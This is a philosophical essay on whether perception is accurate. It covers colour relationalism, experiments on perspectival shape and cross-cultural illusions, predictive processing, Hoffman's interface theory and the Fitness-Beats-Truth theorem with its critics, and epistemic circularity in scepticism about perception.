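Jonathan Cohen argues that more than one viewer can be right. In *The Red and the Real* (2009) he defends relationalism, on which a surface is pure green for one viewer in certain conditions and bluish green for another. This avoids shades that nobody can know, but it seems to make mistakes about colour too rare. In Sellars's example, John called a blue tie green because he saw it under electric light, and he was surely wrong. Cohen can say that in everyday speech "green" means roughly "green to normal viewers in normal light". But the 50 people in the experiment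 were all normal viewers, so this doesn't explain how any of them could be mistaken.

C. L. Hardin argued in *Color for Philosophers* (1988) that physical objects have no colours at all. Orange looks both reddish and yellowish, but one shade of yellow doesn't look like a mixture of anything, and hardly anyone can imagine a reddish green. Nothing about wavelengths corresponds to these facts. Hardin traced them to how the visual system compares signals from different cones, and inferred that colours as we experience them belong to nothing outside us. Physicalists can reply that a surface counts as reddish if the light it reflects would affect long-wave cones more, relative to medium-wave cones, than white light does. The experience can then be right about a property of the object, though nobody without human cones would think of looking for that property. Hardin's own explanation is also incomplete,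 because the comparisons that physiologists have found in early vision don't exactly match the colours that people call pure.

The evidence is strongest against the idea that people see the exact shades of things. Viewers who disagree about which shade is pure green still agree that grass is green and gravestones are grey, so physicalists can claim that people know colours roughly. Because viewers differ, naive realists have to accept that what it is like to see grass can't depend on the grass alone.

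### Does a tilted coin look like an ellipse?

Locke trusted shape more than colour. Yet philosophers have never agreed about whether a tilted coin looks elliptical, and introspection alone has not settled the question. In *Sustained representation of perspectival shape*, Morales, Bax and Firestone (2020) used a test that does not rely on people describing their experience. They reasoned that if a tilted round coin looks in some way like an ellipse, it should make a real ellipse harder to find.

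Participants saw three-dimensional images of coins and had to find the one that was really oval. They took longer when a round coin in the display was tilted than when it faced them, even though they clearly knew it was round. The delay persisted when people viewed the coins for longer, which suggests that it wasn't just the time the visual system needs to correct for the tilt. It also appeared with moving coins, with other shapes and with real objects in ordinary viewing conditions, across nine experiments in all. The researchers concluded that "objects have a remarkably persistent dual character", since we register both the shape a thing has and the shape it presents from where we are.

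Participants recognised the tilted coins as round and found the oval one, so their perspective slowed them down without hiding the coins' shapes. Nautilus' *This vision experiment resolved a centuries old philosophical debate* overstates this result in taking it to mean that people never escape their own perspective.

Tyler Burge, the critic of disjunctivism, and Johannes Burge, a vision scientist, objected on other grounds (Burge and Burge 2022). They agreed that people can become aware of the outline a coin presents, as Renaissance painters learned to do with some difficulty, but denied that this awareness is perception. They also accused Morales and colleagues of inventing an entity between the coin's real shape and the image on the retina. Morales and Firestone replied that they had proposed no such entity and had claimed only that a tilted coin and an oval resemble each other in how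 people represent them. This answers the charge well, but it leaves open what slower searches show about experience.

Henke and Weksler (2024) ask in *(Un)conscious Perspectival Shape and Attention Guidance in Visual Search* whether the representation is conscious. The delay shows that something about the outline affects where people direct their attention, but if this happens unconsciously, it is not evidence of how the coin looks.

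Even if people are conscious of the elliptical outline, the experiments don't help sense-datum theorists much. From a certain spot, a tilted coin blocks an elliptical part of the view, and it would do so even if nobody stood there. A representationalist such as Hill can say that experience represents this property of the coin. Campbell, who includes the viewer's standpoint in his account of seeing, can say that the viewer sees the coin itself from that spot. Consciousness of the outline would count most against philosophers who think that a tilted coin looks round and nothing else.

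### The Müller-Lyer illusion and upbringing

In the 1960s Marshall Segall and colleagues tested nearly 2,000 people in 16 societies on the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because of the fins at their ends. The illusion was strong among residents of Evanston, Illinois, and seemed hardly to exist for the San, hunter-gatherers in southern Africa. The researchers suggested that people who grow up among rectangular buildings learn to see the fins as the corners of rooms and boxes.

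The philosopher Jerry Fodor had used the same illusion to argue that observation is partly independent of theory. People who have measured the lines still see them as unequal, so their beliefs don't determine what they see, and scientists with rival theories can make the same observations. Robert McCauley and Joseph Henrich replied in 2006 that the example was suspect if people raised in other places don't see the illusion at all.

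Amir and Firestone (2025), in *Is visual perception WEIRD?*, argue that the Müller-Lyer illusion almost certainly does not come from culture. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.) They cite an experiment in which guppies raised in a tank with gravel and plants learned to swim to the longer of two lines for food. When shown the Müller-Lyer figure, the fish swam to the line that looks longer to us. Blindfolded people who trace raised versions of the lines also feel them as unequal. One line had to be about 1.3 times as long as the other for the two to feel equal, and 1.28 times as long for them to look equal. People blind from birth feel the illusion too.

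Striking evidence comes from nine children in northern India born with dense cataracts. Surgeons replaced the lens in one eye when the children were between 8 and 16 years old. Two days later, researchers removed the eyepatch and showed them the figure shortly afterwards. All nine saw the illusion. If they had been guessing, the chance of this on a single trial would have been 1 in 512, and each child did several trials.

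Amir and Firestone also found problems in the original study. Segall's team excluded people whose answers looked confused or biased, including more than half the people in some groups. The team wrote that the Zulu results would have been closer to those of the Western groups if no one had been excluded. One tester admitted feeling an urge to correct people who gave unexpected answers. Only the Zulu and the San lived mainly in round houses, yet the illusion was slightly stronger than average among the Zulu. W. H. R. Rivers had reported in 1905 that the illusion was stronger among forest peoples of southern India than among the English.

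Some of the evidence against the cultural explanation is limited. One study found no sign of the illusion in dogs. The study of children who had surgery included only nine, some of whom may have been able to tell light from dark beforehand, and Henrich and colleagues call the test crude. Still, a crude test is enough to refute the claim that people must grow up among rooms and boxes to see the illusion. The evidence is weaker against the claim that culture might affect the illusion's strength.

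Fodor's example therefore still holds. But the result doesn't show that people see lengths accurately, because a mistake about two lines is still a mistake when everyone makes it. A Kantian might welcome signs of a way of seeing that does not depend on visual experience, though we would share it with guppies.

### Circles in Namibia

The Coffer illusion is a black-and-white pattern that most people in Britain and the United States see as rows of sunken rectangular panels, like those in a door. It also contains circles. *Major urban-rural differences in perception of a visual illusion* reports that 97% of participants from those two countries saw only rectangles or saw rectangles first, while 96% of people from traditional Himba villages in Namibia saw only circles or saw circles first.

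Once participants had given a first answer, the researchers asked them whether they could see other shapes. According to blue News' *What you see reveals where you come from* (2025), 81% of the British and American participants saw only rectangles, and another 17% saw rectangles and then circles. Of the villagers, 48% saw only circles and 48% saw circles and then rectangles. A third group, from a Namibian town, fell in between: 19% saw only circles, 67% saw circles and then rectangles, and 13% saw the rectangles first. One villager who saw circles said she recognised houses in the picture, and Himba huts are usually round.

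In *Beyond Muller-Lyer*, Kroupin, Davis and colleagues (2025) also tested other patterns. In one, rows of tiles make parallel lines look slanted to most people in industrialised countries, and in another, wavy lines look like zigzags to them. Most villagers saw both sets of lines as they are. The researchers present their results as a challenge to Amir and Firestone, and think that culture changes even basic visual processing.

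Amir suggests that upbringing may affect what people attend to and report more than it affects basic vision. According to Scientific American's *Why a Classic Psychology Theory about Vision Has Fallen Apart*, more research is needed to show that the shapes of buildings cause the difference. Villagers and townspeople differ in many other ways, perhaps including how long they look. Bressan and Kramer (2021) tested more than 550 people and found that unlimited viewing time weakened the Ebbinghaus illusion, in which a circle looks smaller when larger circles surround it. Two groups could therefore seem to see differently only because one looks longer.

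Reading is a clearer case of culture changing what people see. When meaningless marks replace the middle letters of "west", readers at the right distance may seem to see the whole word. Firestone put such words into sentences that called for "went" or "wart", and readers still reported seeing "west". This suggests that years of practice can change how words look, but that a sentence's meaning has much less effect.

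The Coffer experiment probably shows that people from different places are "seeing through different frameworks", if that means they notice different things first. It doesn't support the stronger idea that they see different worlds, because the circles and rectangles are both in the pattern and many people in every group could find both. The illusions with tiles and wavy lines, unlike the Coffer pattern, have a right answer, which anyone can check with a ruler. As Davidson pointed out about yawls and ketches, we can recognise this kind of disagreement only because the two sides agree about so much else.

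### The brain's predictions

Many neuroscientists now explain both illusions and ordinary seeing with a theory called predictive processing. On this theory, the brain constantly predicts the signals its senses will send, and the senses mostly pass on the difference between prediction and input. The brain then revises its picture of what is out there to reduce this error. The process has many levels, with higher ones predicting large, lasting things such as tomatoes and lower ones predicting details such as edges.

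How far the brain revises its estimate depends on how reliable the input is compared with the prediction:

new estimate = prediction + *w* × (input − prediction)

Here *w* is the input's share of the total reliability, and reliability is one divided by the square of the typical error. Suppose a woman expects a tomato to be 7 centimetres wide, with a typical error of 1 centimetre, but the input from her eyes indicates 9. In dim light, where that input has a typical error of 2 centimetres, *w* is 0.25/(0.25 + 1), or 0.2, and her new estimate is 7.4. In bright light, where the typical error is half a centimetre, *w* is 0.8 and the estimate is 8.6. If *w* were zero, she would see a tomato 7 centimetres wide whatever was in front of her.

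That last case resembles a hallucination, and some neuroscientists call ordinary perception "controlled hallucination" because they think the brain produces what we experience and sensory input constrains it. In 2017 Albert Powers, Christoph Mathys and Philip Corlett repeatedly showed people a checkerboard while playing a faint tone. Participants came to report hearing the tone when only the checkerboard appeared, and people who regularly hear voices did so more often. This suggests that expectation can produce an experience, or at least a report of one.

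The Müller-Lyer illusion is not easy for predictive processing to explain. Someone who knows that the lines are equal should predict equal lines, yet they still look unequal to her. Defenders of the theory answer that low levels of perceptual processing have strong expectations of their own, which beliefs hardly affect. They may be right, but this answer makes the theory harder to test, because a defender can explain almost any result afterwards by saying that the relevant expectation was strong or weak.

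Three of the best-known defenders of predictive processing disagree about whether the theory implies that we are cut off from the world. Jakob Hohwy argues in *The Predictive Mind* (2013) that it does, because the brain has to infer the causes of its sensory signals and can check its conclusions only against more signals. He describes the brain as sitting behind an "evidentiary boundary" and regards perception as indirect. Andy Clark, in *Surfing Uncertainty* (2016), thinks that prediction is how animals make contact with their surroundings. People move about, handle things and keep correcting their expectations, so he would rather call hallucination "uncontrolled perception" than call perception "controlled hallucination", a phrase that Anil Seth's *Being You* (2021) made popular. Seth's own view is in between. He holds that the brain constructs everything we experience, and that colours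 exist only in the interaction between brains and the world, but also that things such as trains are solid and move whether or not anyone perceives them.

All three accept much the same account of the brain, so that account does not show which of them is right. Hohwy is right that the brain gets evidence about tomatoes only through the senses. But the brain uses the signals, while the woman sees a tomato. To show that she perceives it indirectly, Hohwy would have to show that she is aware of the signals or the predictions, and that claim is not part of the theory.

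The theory fits representationalism most naturally, because a prediction, like a map, can be accurate or inaccurate. It fits naive realism less well, because the same kind of process produces both seeing and hallucinating. Naive realists can reply that the tomato itself keeps correcting the process only in seeing. But they hold that the tomato is a constituent of the experience, and the theory treats it only as a cause.

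### Who measured the lines?

The researchers in each of these experiments already had a view about how things really were. Segall's team had measured their lines, and Hurvich's team had used an instrument to find the wavelengths of their lights. Without such measurements, they could have recorded what people reported but could not have called any report an error. In the Müller-Lyer case, people have good reason to trust the ruler over their eyes, because laying a strip of paper along each line gives the same answer, but they also need their eyes to use the ruler and the paper.

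Experiments can therefore expose particular errors by relying on other perceptions, but, as Price argued, science cannot discredit perception as a whole. Experiments also cannot show that perception is generally accurate. A psychologist in a perfect simulation could print two lines, measure them, find that her students saw one as longer, and get the same results as Segall.

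## Did evolution shape perception to be accurate?

Experiments cannot show that perception is generally accurate, but evolution might give us a reason to believe it. An animal that misjudged the distance to a branch, or took a leopard for a log, would probably have left fewer descendants than one that saw them as they were. We descend from the animals that survived, so our perceptions should be mostly accurate. Many vision scientists accept this argument. Stephen Palmer, for example, writes in a textbook that vision is useful "precisely because it is so accurate" (quoted in Prakash, Stephens and colleagues, *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*).

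Donald Hoffman, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Irvine, once accepted the argument too. On Edge, a website that publishes essays by scientists, he recalled thinking it was enough to ask how inaccurate perception could be useful. He now believes perception is useful because it is inaccurate. Natural selection favors traits that increase reproduction, and spending less time and energy on perception may do that.

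### Icons on a desktop

Hoffman calls his alternative the interface theory of perception. The icon for a file on a computer screen may be blue, rectangular and in the bottom corner, but the file is none of these things. The icon is useful because it hides the computer's circuits and voltages from the user. Hoffman thinks that tomatoes are like icons, and that space and time are like the desktop on which icons appear. He thinks we should still take what we see seriously, since dragging an icon to the trash can destroy a month's work and stepping in front of a train can kill. But he thinks the train we see resembles what is really there no more than the icon resembles the file. Hoffman therefore rejects even Locke's view that our ideas of shape resemble something in objects.

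### Foragers that see too much

In *Natural selection and veridical perceptions* (2010), Mark, Marion and Hoffman tested the standard argument with simulated animals that compete for food. Two animals at a time choose among three territories, each with 1 to 100 units of food. One kind of animal sees the exact amounts. The other sees a territory as green if its food exceeds some threshold and red otherwise.

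In the simplest game, more food is always better. An animal that sees only whether a territory's food is above or below a threshold does best with a threshold of about 58. If it chooses first, it gets about 70 units on average, nearly as much as the 75.5 it would get by choosing first and always finding the best territory. The researchers assumed that seeing more takes longer, so the simple animal chose first, and they reduced each animal's payoff according to the information it used. The simple animals drove the others to extinction unless this penalty was very small or the threshold was a bad one.

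The simple animals still perceive something true, because every green territory has more food than every red one. To remove even this, Mark and colleagues made the payoff highest at 50 units and lower on either side, much as a little dew may be better for a thirsty mouse than a large lake. Three strategies then competed:

- Truth: the animal sees the exact amount of food and knows the payoff for every amount.
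- Critical realist: the animal sees low amounts as red, middling ones as yellow and high ones as green, so its colours follow the order of the amounts.
- Interface: the animal sees amounts near 50 as green, amounts somewhat further away on either side as yellow, and both extremes as red, so its colours follow the payoffs.

An interface animal cannot tell 5 units from 95. The table gives each strategy's average payoff against an interface animal, first with no deduction for information and then with 10% deducted from the truth strategy's average payoff.

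| Strategy | Free information | Costly information |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 64.46 | 58.01 |
| Critical realist | 59.05 | 58.66 |
| Interface | 61.77 | 61.38 |

The truth strategy won when its costs were below about 4.3% of its payoff, and the interface strategy won when they were higher. With 30 territories, the interface strategy already won at 2.8%. The critical realists died out whenever there were interface animals in the population. This is the most telling result, because both strategies use three colours and pay the same price. (Mark and colleagues call the truth strategy "naive realist", but they mean only that it registers everything exactly.)

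The researchers concluded that natural selection can eliminate accurate perception, not that it always does. Hoffman later went further in *The Interface Theory of Perception*, maintaining that accurate perceptions are never fitter than equally complex ones tuned to payoffs. The table is compatible with this, since exact perception wins in the free-information column by using far more information. But it also shows that the accurate animals lost because gathering that information reduced their fitness, not because accuracy itself harmed them.

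### The Fitness-Beats-Truth theorem

Prakash and colleagues, including Hoffman, then proved a theorem that does not depend on how much effort it takes to gather information. In their model, the world is in one of many possible states, each of which tends to produce certain sensations, and an animal has to choose between things that give it different sensations. They compare two strategies that use the same sensations, the same knowledge of how common each state is, and the same payoffs. An animal using the Truth strategy works out the most probable cause of each sensation and chooses the sensation whose most probable cause has the highest payoff. An animal using the Fitness-only strategy averages the payoffs of all the possible causes of each sensation, weighted by their probability, and chooses the sensation with the highest average.

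In their example there are three foods and two sensations, which we can think of as smells, A and B.

| Food | How common | Payoff | Chance of smell A | Chance of smell B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superb | 1/7 | 20 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Good | 3/7 | 4 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Fair | 3/7 | 3 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

Food that smells of A is most probably good, and food that smells of B is most probably fair. The Truth animal compares the payoffs of good and fair food, 4 and 3, and chooses A. But food that smells of B has a one in five chance of being superb, with a payoff of 20. The average payoff of B is 0.2 × 20 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.6 × 3 = 6.6, while that of A is only 5, so the Fitness-only animal chooses B and does better.

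The theorem states that if an animal has *n* possible sensations, then over all possible payoffs and all ways of distributing the states, the probability that Fitness-only strictly dominates Truth is at least (*n* − 3)/(*n* − 1). That is one third for four sensations, 78% for ten and 98% for a hundred. The proof uses the fact that Fitness-only never chooses a sensation with a lower average payoff, so it can fail to dominate only if both strategies favour the same sensation. Prakash and colleagues put the chance of that at 2/(*n* − 1).

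This estimate treats the two favourites as unrelated, because the payoffs could be almost anything. But a sensation's average payoff depends partly on the payoff of its most probable cause. If every sensation had only one possible cause, the two strategies would always agree, however many sensations there were. The theorem therefore matters most when each sensation could come from many states with very different payoffs.

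Despite its name, the Truth strategy is also not clearly more concerned with truth than Fitness-only. Suppose there is a 40% chance of rain. Someone who thinks it will probably stay dry and leaves her umbrella at home is following the Truth strategy. Someone who weighs the chance of getting soaked against the nuisance of carrying an umbrella is following Fitness-only, and she pays at least as much attention to the facts about the weather. The theorem shows that acting on all the probabilities is better than acting on a single best guess, and a believer in accurate perception can agree. Prakash and colleagues would answer that natural selection could lead an animal to make the right choice without estimating anything about the world. That is true, but the theorem assumes that animals using either strategy have the same sensations, so it does not show which sensations would evolve.

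### Four states and three questions

A model small enough to check completely makes it easier to see whether a less informative way of perceiving can be better. *When Does Less Information Pay?* (Shtraukh-Adamsky, Adamsky and colleagues, 2026) describes a world with four equally likely states, 00, 01, 10 and 11, and three tasks, in which an animal must say whether the first digit is 1, whether the second digit is 1, or whether the two digits differ. A way of perceiving sorts the states into groups that the animal can tell apart. Two groups of two give it one bit of information, because perceiving the group cuts four possibilities to two. The table lists four of the fifteen possible groupings, with the best possible score on each task.

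| Groups | Bits | First digit | Second digit | Digits differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 and 01; 10 and 11 | 1 | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 00 and 10; 01; 11 | 1.5 | 75% | 100% | 75% |
| 00 and 01; 10; 11 | 1.5 | 100% | 75% | 75% |
| 00; 01; 10; 11 | 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On the first task, the one-bit grouping does better than the second-row grouping, even though the second-row grouping provides half a bit more information. An animal that cannot tell 00 from 10 has to guess the first digit in those states, and it will be wrong in one of them. The extra information is about something other than the first digit. In this sense, Hoffman is right that knowing more about the world need not help.

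But the third row has the same groups as the first, except that the animal can also tell 10 from 11. It can ignore the new distinction and answer as before, so its best score cannot fall. Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues checked all 135 cases in which one grouping refines another. The finer grouping had a higher best score in 90 cases and the same best score in 45.

Only an animal that perceives all four states separately can solve all three tasks, because any two states require different answers in two of the tasks. An animal with the one-bit grouping averages 67% across the three tasks if it can choose its answers separately for each. The full grouping provides one more bit and averages 100%, so it is the better choice as long as the extra bit reduces the animal's payoff by less than a third of the payoff for a correct answer.

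### What the models count as truth

Jonathan Cohen, who defends the relational theory of colour, argues in *Perceptual representation, veridicality, and the interface theory of perception* (2015) that Hoffman's case rests on mistakes about representation, including what makes a perception accurate. One of his objections, published in Leiter Reports (2019), is that Hoffman counts a perception as accurate only if it is identical with what it represents. Hoffman rejected this objection in *More on whether evolution really selects for veridical perception* (Leiter Reports, 2019). The objection also does not fit the 2010 simulations, where the critical realist's colours only have to follow the order of the amounts.

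Cohen's more damaging objection is that the interface animals represent payoffs accurately. The simulations therefore show that accurate perception of payoffs beats accurate perception of amounts, in a game the researchers designed so that the two would diverge. Hoffman can reply that payoffs are not features of the world alone. Prakash and colleagues make them depend on the animal, its condition and what it is doing, so the same meadow has one payoff for a rabbit and another for a lion. But a meadow would feed a rabbit even if no rabbit ever saw it, so its payoff is still a mind-independent fact about the meadow's relation to rabbits. If Cohen is right, Hoffman's simulations support only the claim that animals may perceive how useful things are and not how much of them there is.

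Selection does not always favour accuracy about payoffs either. In the simulations in *Evolving useful delusions* (2014), agents played cooperation games and came to misperceive the payoffs. In some conditions these misperceptions kept everyone cooperating, even though an agent that began to see the real payoffs could have exploited its neighbours for a while. This result supports Hoffman, but it concerns how agents value cooperation, which is very different from seeing an object such as a tomato.

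The psychologist Barton Anderson objected in 2015 that an animal needs to know more than how good its situation is, as Dalla Riva reports in *Between Interface and Truth*. Animals have to keep many things within limits, such as the salt in their bodies. If an animal perceives too little salt and too much salt in the same way, it can tell that something is wrong but not whether to eat salt or drink water. It has to perceive the amounts in order, from low to high. Hoffman could answer that eating salt and drinking water have different payoffs, so an interface tuned to both would distinguish the two conditions. That is true, but such an interface would recover the distinction he thought selection would erase.

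### Many goals, one pair of eyes

Real animals pursue many goals, but the 2010 simulations included only one. In *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (2022), Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues imagine a frog whose eggs hatch only in moderately salty water. An interface that didn't distinguish very fresh pools from very salty ones would serve the frog well for laying eggs, but not for finding food if the best larvae to eat live in fresh water.

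Their simulations had 11 amounts of a resource, and each animal saw every amount as either red or green. Perception counted as accurate if every amount seen as one colour was smaller than every amount seen as the other. About 1% of the initial, random animals perceived accurately. Each animal made 100 choices per generation and left more offspring if those choices paid off. With a single goal, accurate perception dominated in 8% of the simulations after 1,500 generations, much as Hoffman would expect. It dominated in 12% with five possible goals, in most simulations with 200, and in 97% with 2,000. With just two goals, it dominated every time if their payoffs hardly overlapped.

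In 2012, Hoffman and Manish Singh saw no reason why serving more goals should make perception more truthful, but left the question open until someone built the models. Prakash and colleagues also reply to the objection that payoffs change. They argue that the theorem applies at every moment because both strategies face the same payoffs at that moment. But in the theorem, an animal can re-rank its sensations whenever the payoffs change, while the sensations themselves stay the same. Berke and colleagues asked which sensations would serve an animal best over a lifetime of changing payoffs, which the theorem does not address.

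A defender of interface theory could also suggest that what we see changes with our goals, so the pool looks different to a hungry frog. Berke and colleagues assume that perception does not change with goals, and admit that this assumption is controversial. Psychologists had reported, for example, that hills look steeper to people wearing heavy backpacks, but the effect disappeared when experimenters gave participants another explanation for the backpack. The Müller-Lyer illusion also persists even when we know the lines are equal, which suggests that perception is fairly insensitive to what we think and want.

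Dalla Riva proved a general version of the result. If an animal has to use one fixed way of perceiving for many tasks, selection favours preserving exactly the distinctions that matter to at least one task, as far as the animal's capacity allows. States that never need different treatment can look the same without reducing the animal's fitness. The theorem of Prakash and colleagues covers the special case of a single task, and the four-state world is an example with three.

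Other researchers reached similar conclusions by different routes. Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues cite Manolo Martínez (2019) for the point that some information is useful only in combination. If an animal in their model had to say whether two digits differed, and detected each with a different sense, it would need both senses, though neither would help alone. Angelucci et al., in *Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception*, model a changing environment. Up to a point, animals that pick up apparently useless information do better there, even when their rivals use just as many bits. In the game where 50 units is best, for instance, an interface animal sees 20 and 80 alike, so if the best amount became 80, it could not tell that amount from 20. Mattes (2026), who reused the code of Berke and colleagues, also studied changing environments. According to *Three Dimensional Spatial Cognition* (2024),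 animals such as bees and bats need accurate internal models of the space around them, although shortcuts may be enough for other purposes.

These results don't show that evolution made perception accurate in general. An animal that sees only red and green learns very little about 11 different amounts, even if what it learns is true. Perception also uses resources. Marzen and DeDeo conclude in *The evolution of lossy compression* (2015) that when an environment grows more complex faster than animals find more efficient ways to process information, their perception will stall at the threshold between coarse and fine. We should expect people to perceive accurately what their ancestors often needed to know for many purposes, such as where solid things are and which of them are bigger. We have less reason to expect accuracy about exact shades of colour, or about things that never affected anyone's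 survival.

### From payoffs to conscious agents

Hoffman draws a conclusion about the world as well as about perception. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Natural selection favours perceptions that raise payoffs, whether or not they match the world.
2. The chance that such perceptions match the world's structure is almost nil.
3. Space, time and physical objects are the form that our perceptions take.
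4. So space, time and physical objects do not exist apart from perceivers.

In support of step 2, Prakash, Hoffman and others proved in 2020 that a payoff function chosen at random will almost never preserve structures such as order. There are 3,628,800 ways to assign ten different payoffs to ten amounts of food, and the payoffs rise with the amounts in only one of them. But payoffs in nature are not random, since similar amounts of food usually do an animal similar amounts of good. The proof also covers only a single payoff function, and an animal with many goals may need to perceive an order that it could ignore if it had only one of those goals.

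Step 4 would not follow even if step 2 were true. If the accuracy of our perceptions made no difference to selection, perceiving objects in space would give us little reason to believe that they exist, but it would not give us reason to believe that they don't. Similarly, a fortune-teller's prediction of rain gives us no reason to expect either rain or sunshine. Hoffman may reply that the world could have countless structures, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if it had the one we perceive. But it would not be a coincidence if animals had to deal with that structure to survive.

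The desktop analogy doesn't help with this step. Two icons usually stand for two different files, and deleting an icon deletes something in the machine. An interface with no such connections would be useless, so the analogy is compatible with the structural realist's claim that we know something of the world's structure. Engineers had to look inside computers for us to know that files aren't blue and rectangular. If everything we perceive is an icon, nobody has looked behind the icons in this way.

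Hoffman and Chetan Prakash propose that a network of conscious agents lies behind our perceptions. In their mathematical model, an agent has experiences, chooses actions based on them, and by acting affects what it experiences next. Their principle of "conscious realism" treats an agent's world as another agent (*Building the Observer into the System* (2014)), so each agent's actions change the experiences of others. This is a form of idealism with many minds and without Berkeley's God. Prentner, in *Dr Goff, Tear Down This Wall!*, uses interface theory as the starting point for a science of consciousness. But neither the simulations nor the theorem favours conscious agents over atoms. The theorem does not specify what the states of the world are, so even if it counts against believing in tomatoes, it does not support any other account of what exists.

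### Using evolution against perception

Hoffman's argument also threatens its own premises. Biologists learned about natural selection by studying fossils, finches and fruit flies. If no such objects exist in space and time, no ancestors competed for food, and the argument can no longer appeal to the process that was supposed to have shaped our perceptions. Prakash and colleagues similarly rely on everyday knowledge. To show that payoffs often peak at a middle amount, they point out that too little water kills by thirst and too much by drowning, but this gives a reason only to someone who believes that water exists.

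One could reply that Hoffman does not need to accept the biology himself. He can argue, as a sceptic can against Price, that people who accept both evolution and the accuracy of perception hold conflicting beliefs. This is a legitimate way to argue, but it shows at most that evolution, accurate perception and Hoffman's account of how selection works cannot all be true. We could reject his account of selection, and the simulations with many goals are a good reason to do so. Hoffman also could not use the argument to establish that the world lacks space and objects, because he would no longer be asserting its premises.

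Another reply is that the theorem requires only "Universal Darwinism", the idea that whatever copies itself more successfully becomes more common, which could apply even to things that are not animals and do not exist in space. But *On the Evolution of Subjective Experience* (2020) calls the basic result circular, since on this definition evolution favours whatever improves fitness, and objects that the theorem does not show which features do so. More importantly, the outcome in the simulations depended on how many goals the animals had, how many resources information required and whether what they perceived changed with their goals. To find out which of these conditions applied to our ancestors, we have to study animals, brains and environments. We cannot work out from the abstract version alone whether human perception is accurate, and to use the biological evidence, Hoffman must rely on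 perceptions that he says do not match the world.

He can add that his conclusion is about perception, not mathematics, so we can still trust the proof. That seems right, but a proof shows only what follows from its assumptions, and we need observation to learn whether those assumptions hold for us. The standard argument, which concludes from evolution that human perception is mostly accurate, relies on observation just as much. It is epistemically circular, because we use perception to learn about evolution.

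## Can we trust perception without an independent check?

The appeal to evolution assumes that perception is accurate, and sceptics believe every other attempt to justify trusting perception does too. They conclude that a woman who sees a tomato on her kitchen table has no good reason to believe it is there.

1. Her belief is justified only if she has a good reason to think that appearances are accurate.
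2. Any such reason would itself rest on perception, and so would take for granted what it was meant to support.
3. So she has no good reason to think that appearances are accurate.
4. So her belief is not justified, and neither is anyone else's perceptual belief.

According to the comparison argument, nobody can compare a belief with its object. The argument that perception needs an independent check concerns only the reasons people have, so the objections to the comparison argument don't answer it.

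According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people often accept step 1 because they think we are aware only of inner appearances. If the woman must infer from a picture in her mind that there is a tomato outside it, she seems to need evidence that such pictures are usually accurate. Direct realists reject the inner picture but can still accept step 1, since they may think she must know whether she is seeing or hallucinating before she relies on her experience. Berkeley's idealism doesn't remove the problem either. For Berkeley, a real tomato and a hallucinated one are different collections of ideas, but both can include the same red look, so the woman still needs a reason to think this look belongs to a real tomato.

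Another version of the argument supposes that the woman is a brain in a vat with no tomato nearby. She would have the same experiences, so the sceptic says she doesn't know that she isn't such a brain. But if she knew that there was a tomato in front of her, she could work out that she wasn't one. The sceptic concludes that she doesn't know that there is a tomato.

Fred Dretske and Robert Nozick blocked this argument by proposing that someone knows something only if she would not believe it if it were false. The woman's belief that there is a tomato meets this condition, because without one she would see a bare table. But her belief that she isn't a brain in a vat doesn't meet it, because a brain in a vat would believe the same thing. On this account she can know that there is a tomato without knowing that she isn't a brain in a vat with no tomato nearby, which most philosophers find hard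 to accept. The condition also seems too strict. Someone who left ice in the hot sun all afternoon knows that it has melted, although she would still believe so if some freak accident had preserved it.

James Pryor, an American philosopher, points out that the argument about the vat threatens knowledge more than justification. Even if the woman can't know that she isn't deceived, it may be reasonable for her to assume that she isn't. *The Skeptic and the Dogmatist* (Pryor 2000) therefore gives the sceptic a better argument. If the woman knows that she isn't deceived, this knowledge rests on things she has perceived, but she needed it before she could learn anything by perceiving. This is the same circle as in step 2.

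### The goldfinch at the window

Suppose you say there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, and a friend wants to test your eyesight. Each method that Alston (1986) considers in *Epistemic Circularity* relies on perception. If she looks for herself, she relies on her own eyes. If she sets up a camera, someone has to look at the photographs, and if a second instrument reads the photographs, someone has to read that instrument. Even if ecologists could calculate where every goldfinch must be, as Le Verrier calculated the position of Neptune, they would have based their science on observations.

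Less direct arguments for trusting perception also rely on it. People who trust their senses make successful predictions, but they have to look to see whether a prediction has come true. Observers usually agree with one another, but we learn this by listening to them. Some philosophers have argued that without reliable perception we could not share a language. Alston replies that we know only from observation that people are not born with a common language.

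He did not claim to have shown that every possible argument is circular. Descartes tried to prove by reason alone that a perfect God would not let us be deceived. Such a proof would avoid the circle if it worked, but few philosophers now think it does. An inference to the best explanation could also avoid the circle, but only if we can know without using our senses that simpler explanations of experience are more likely to be true. Step 2 is therefore well supported, and most replies to the sceptic dispute step 1.

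Alston himself gave a reason to reject step 1. Suppose you use perception to check a large sample of perceptual beliefs, find that 97% are true, and conclude that perception is reliable. Your argument is epistemically circular, but unlike an ordinary circular argument, it doesn't include its conclusion among its premises. Alston, who introduced the term, argued that epistemic circularity need not prevent you from justifying your conclusion. If looking is normally enough to justify a belief about a goldfinch, you are justified in your premises before you have any view about whether perception is reliable.

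Alston questioned the demand that looking be backed by a justified belief that looking is reliable. If looking is not enough without that belief, then by the same reasoning the two together are not enough without a further justified belief that the combination is reliable, and so on without end. If we have to stop somewhere, he saw no reason not to stop with looking alone.

This is a strong objection to step 1, but it doesn't make the circular argument useful against doubt. Thomas Reid compared such arguments to asking a man whether he is honest. Alston agreed that they cannot persuade anyone who really doubts her senses, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* quotes his later admission that someone could also say of crystal ball gazing that, if it is reliable, its record will show that it is.

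### Moore's hands

The English philosopher G. E. Moore offered a much shorter argument in his 1939 lecture *Proof of an External World*. He raised one hand and said "Here is one hand", then raised the other and said "and here is another". Since hands are external objects, he concluded that external objects exist. He admitted that he could not prove he was holding up a hand, but maintained that people can know things they can't prove.

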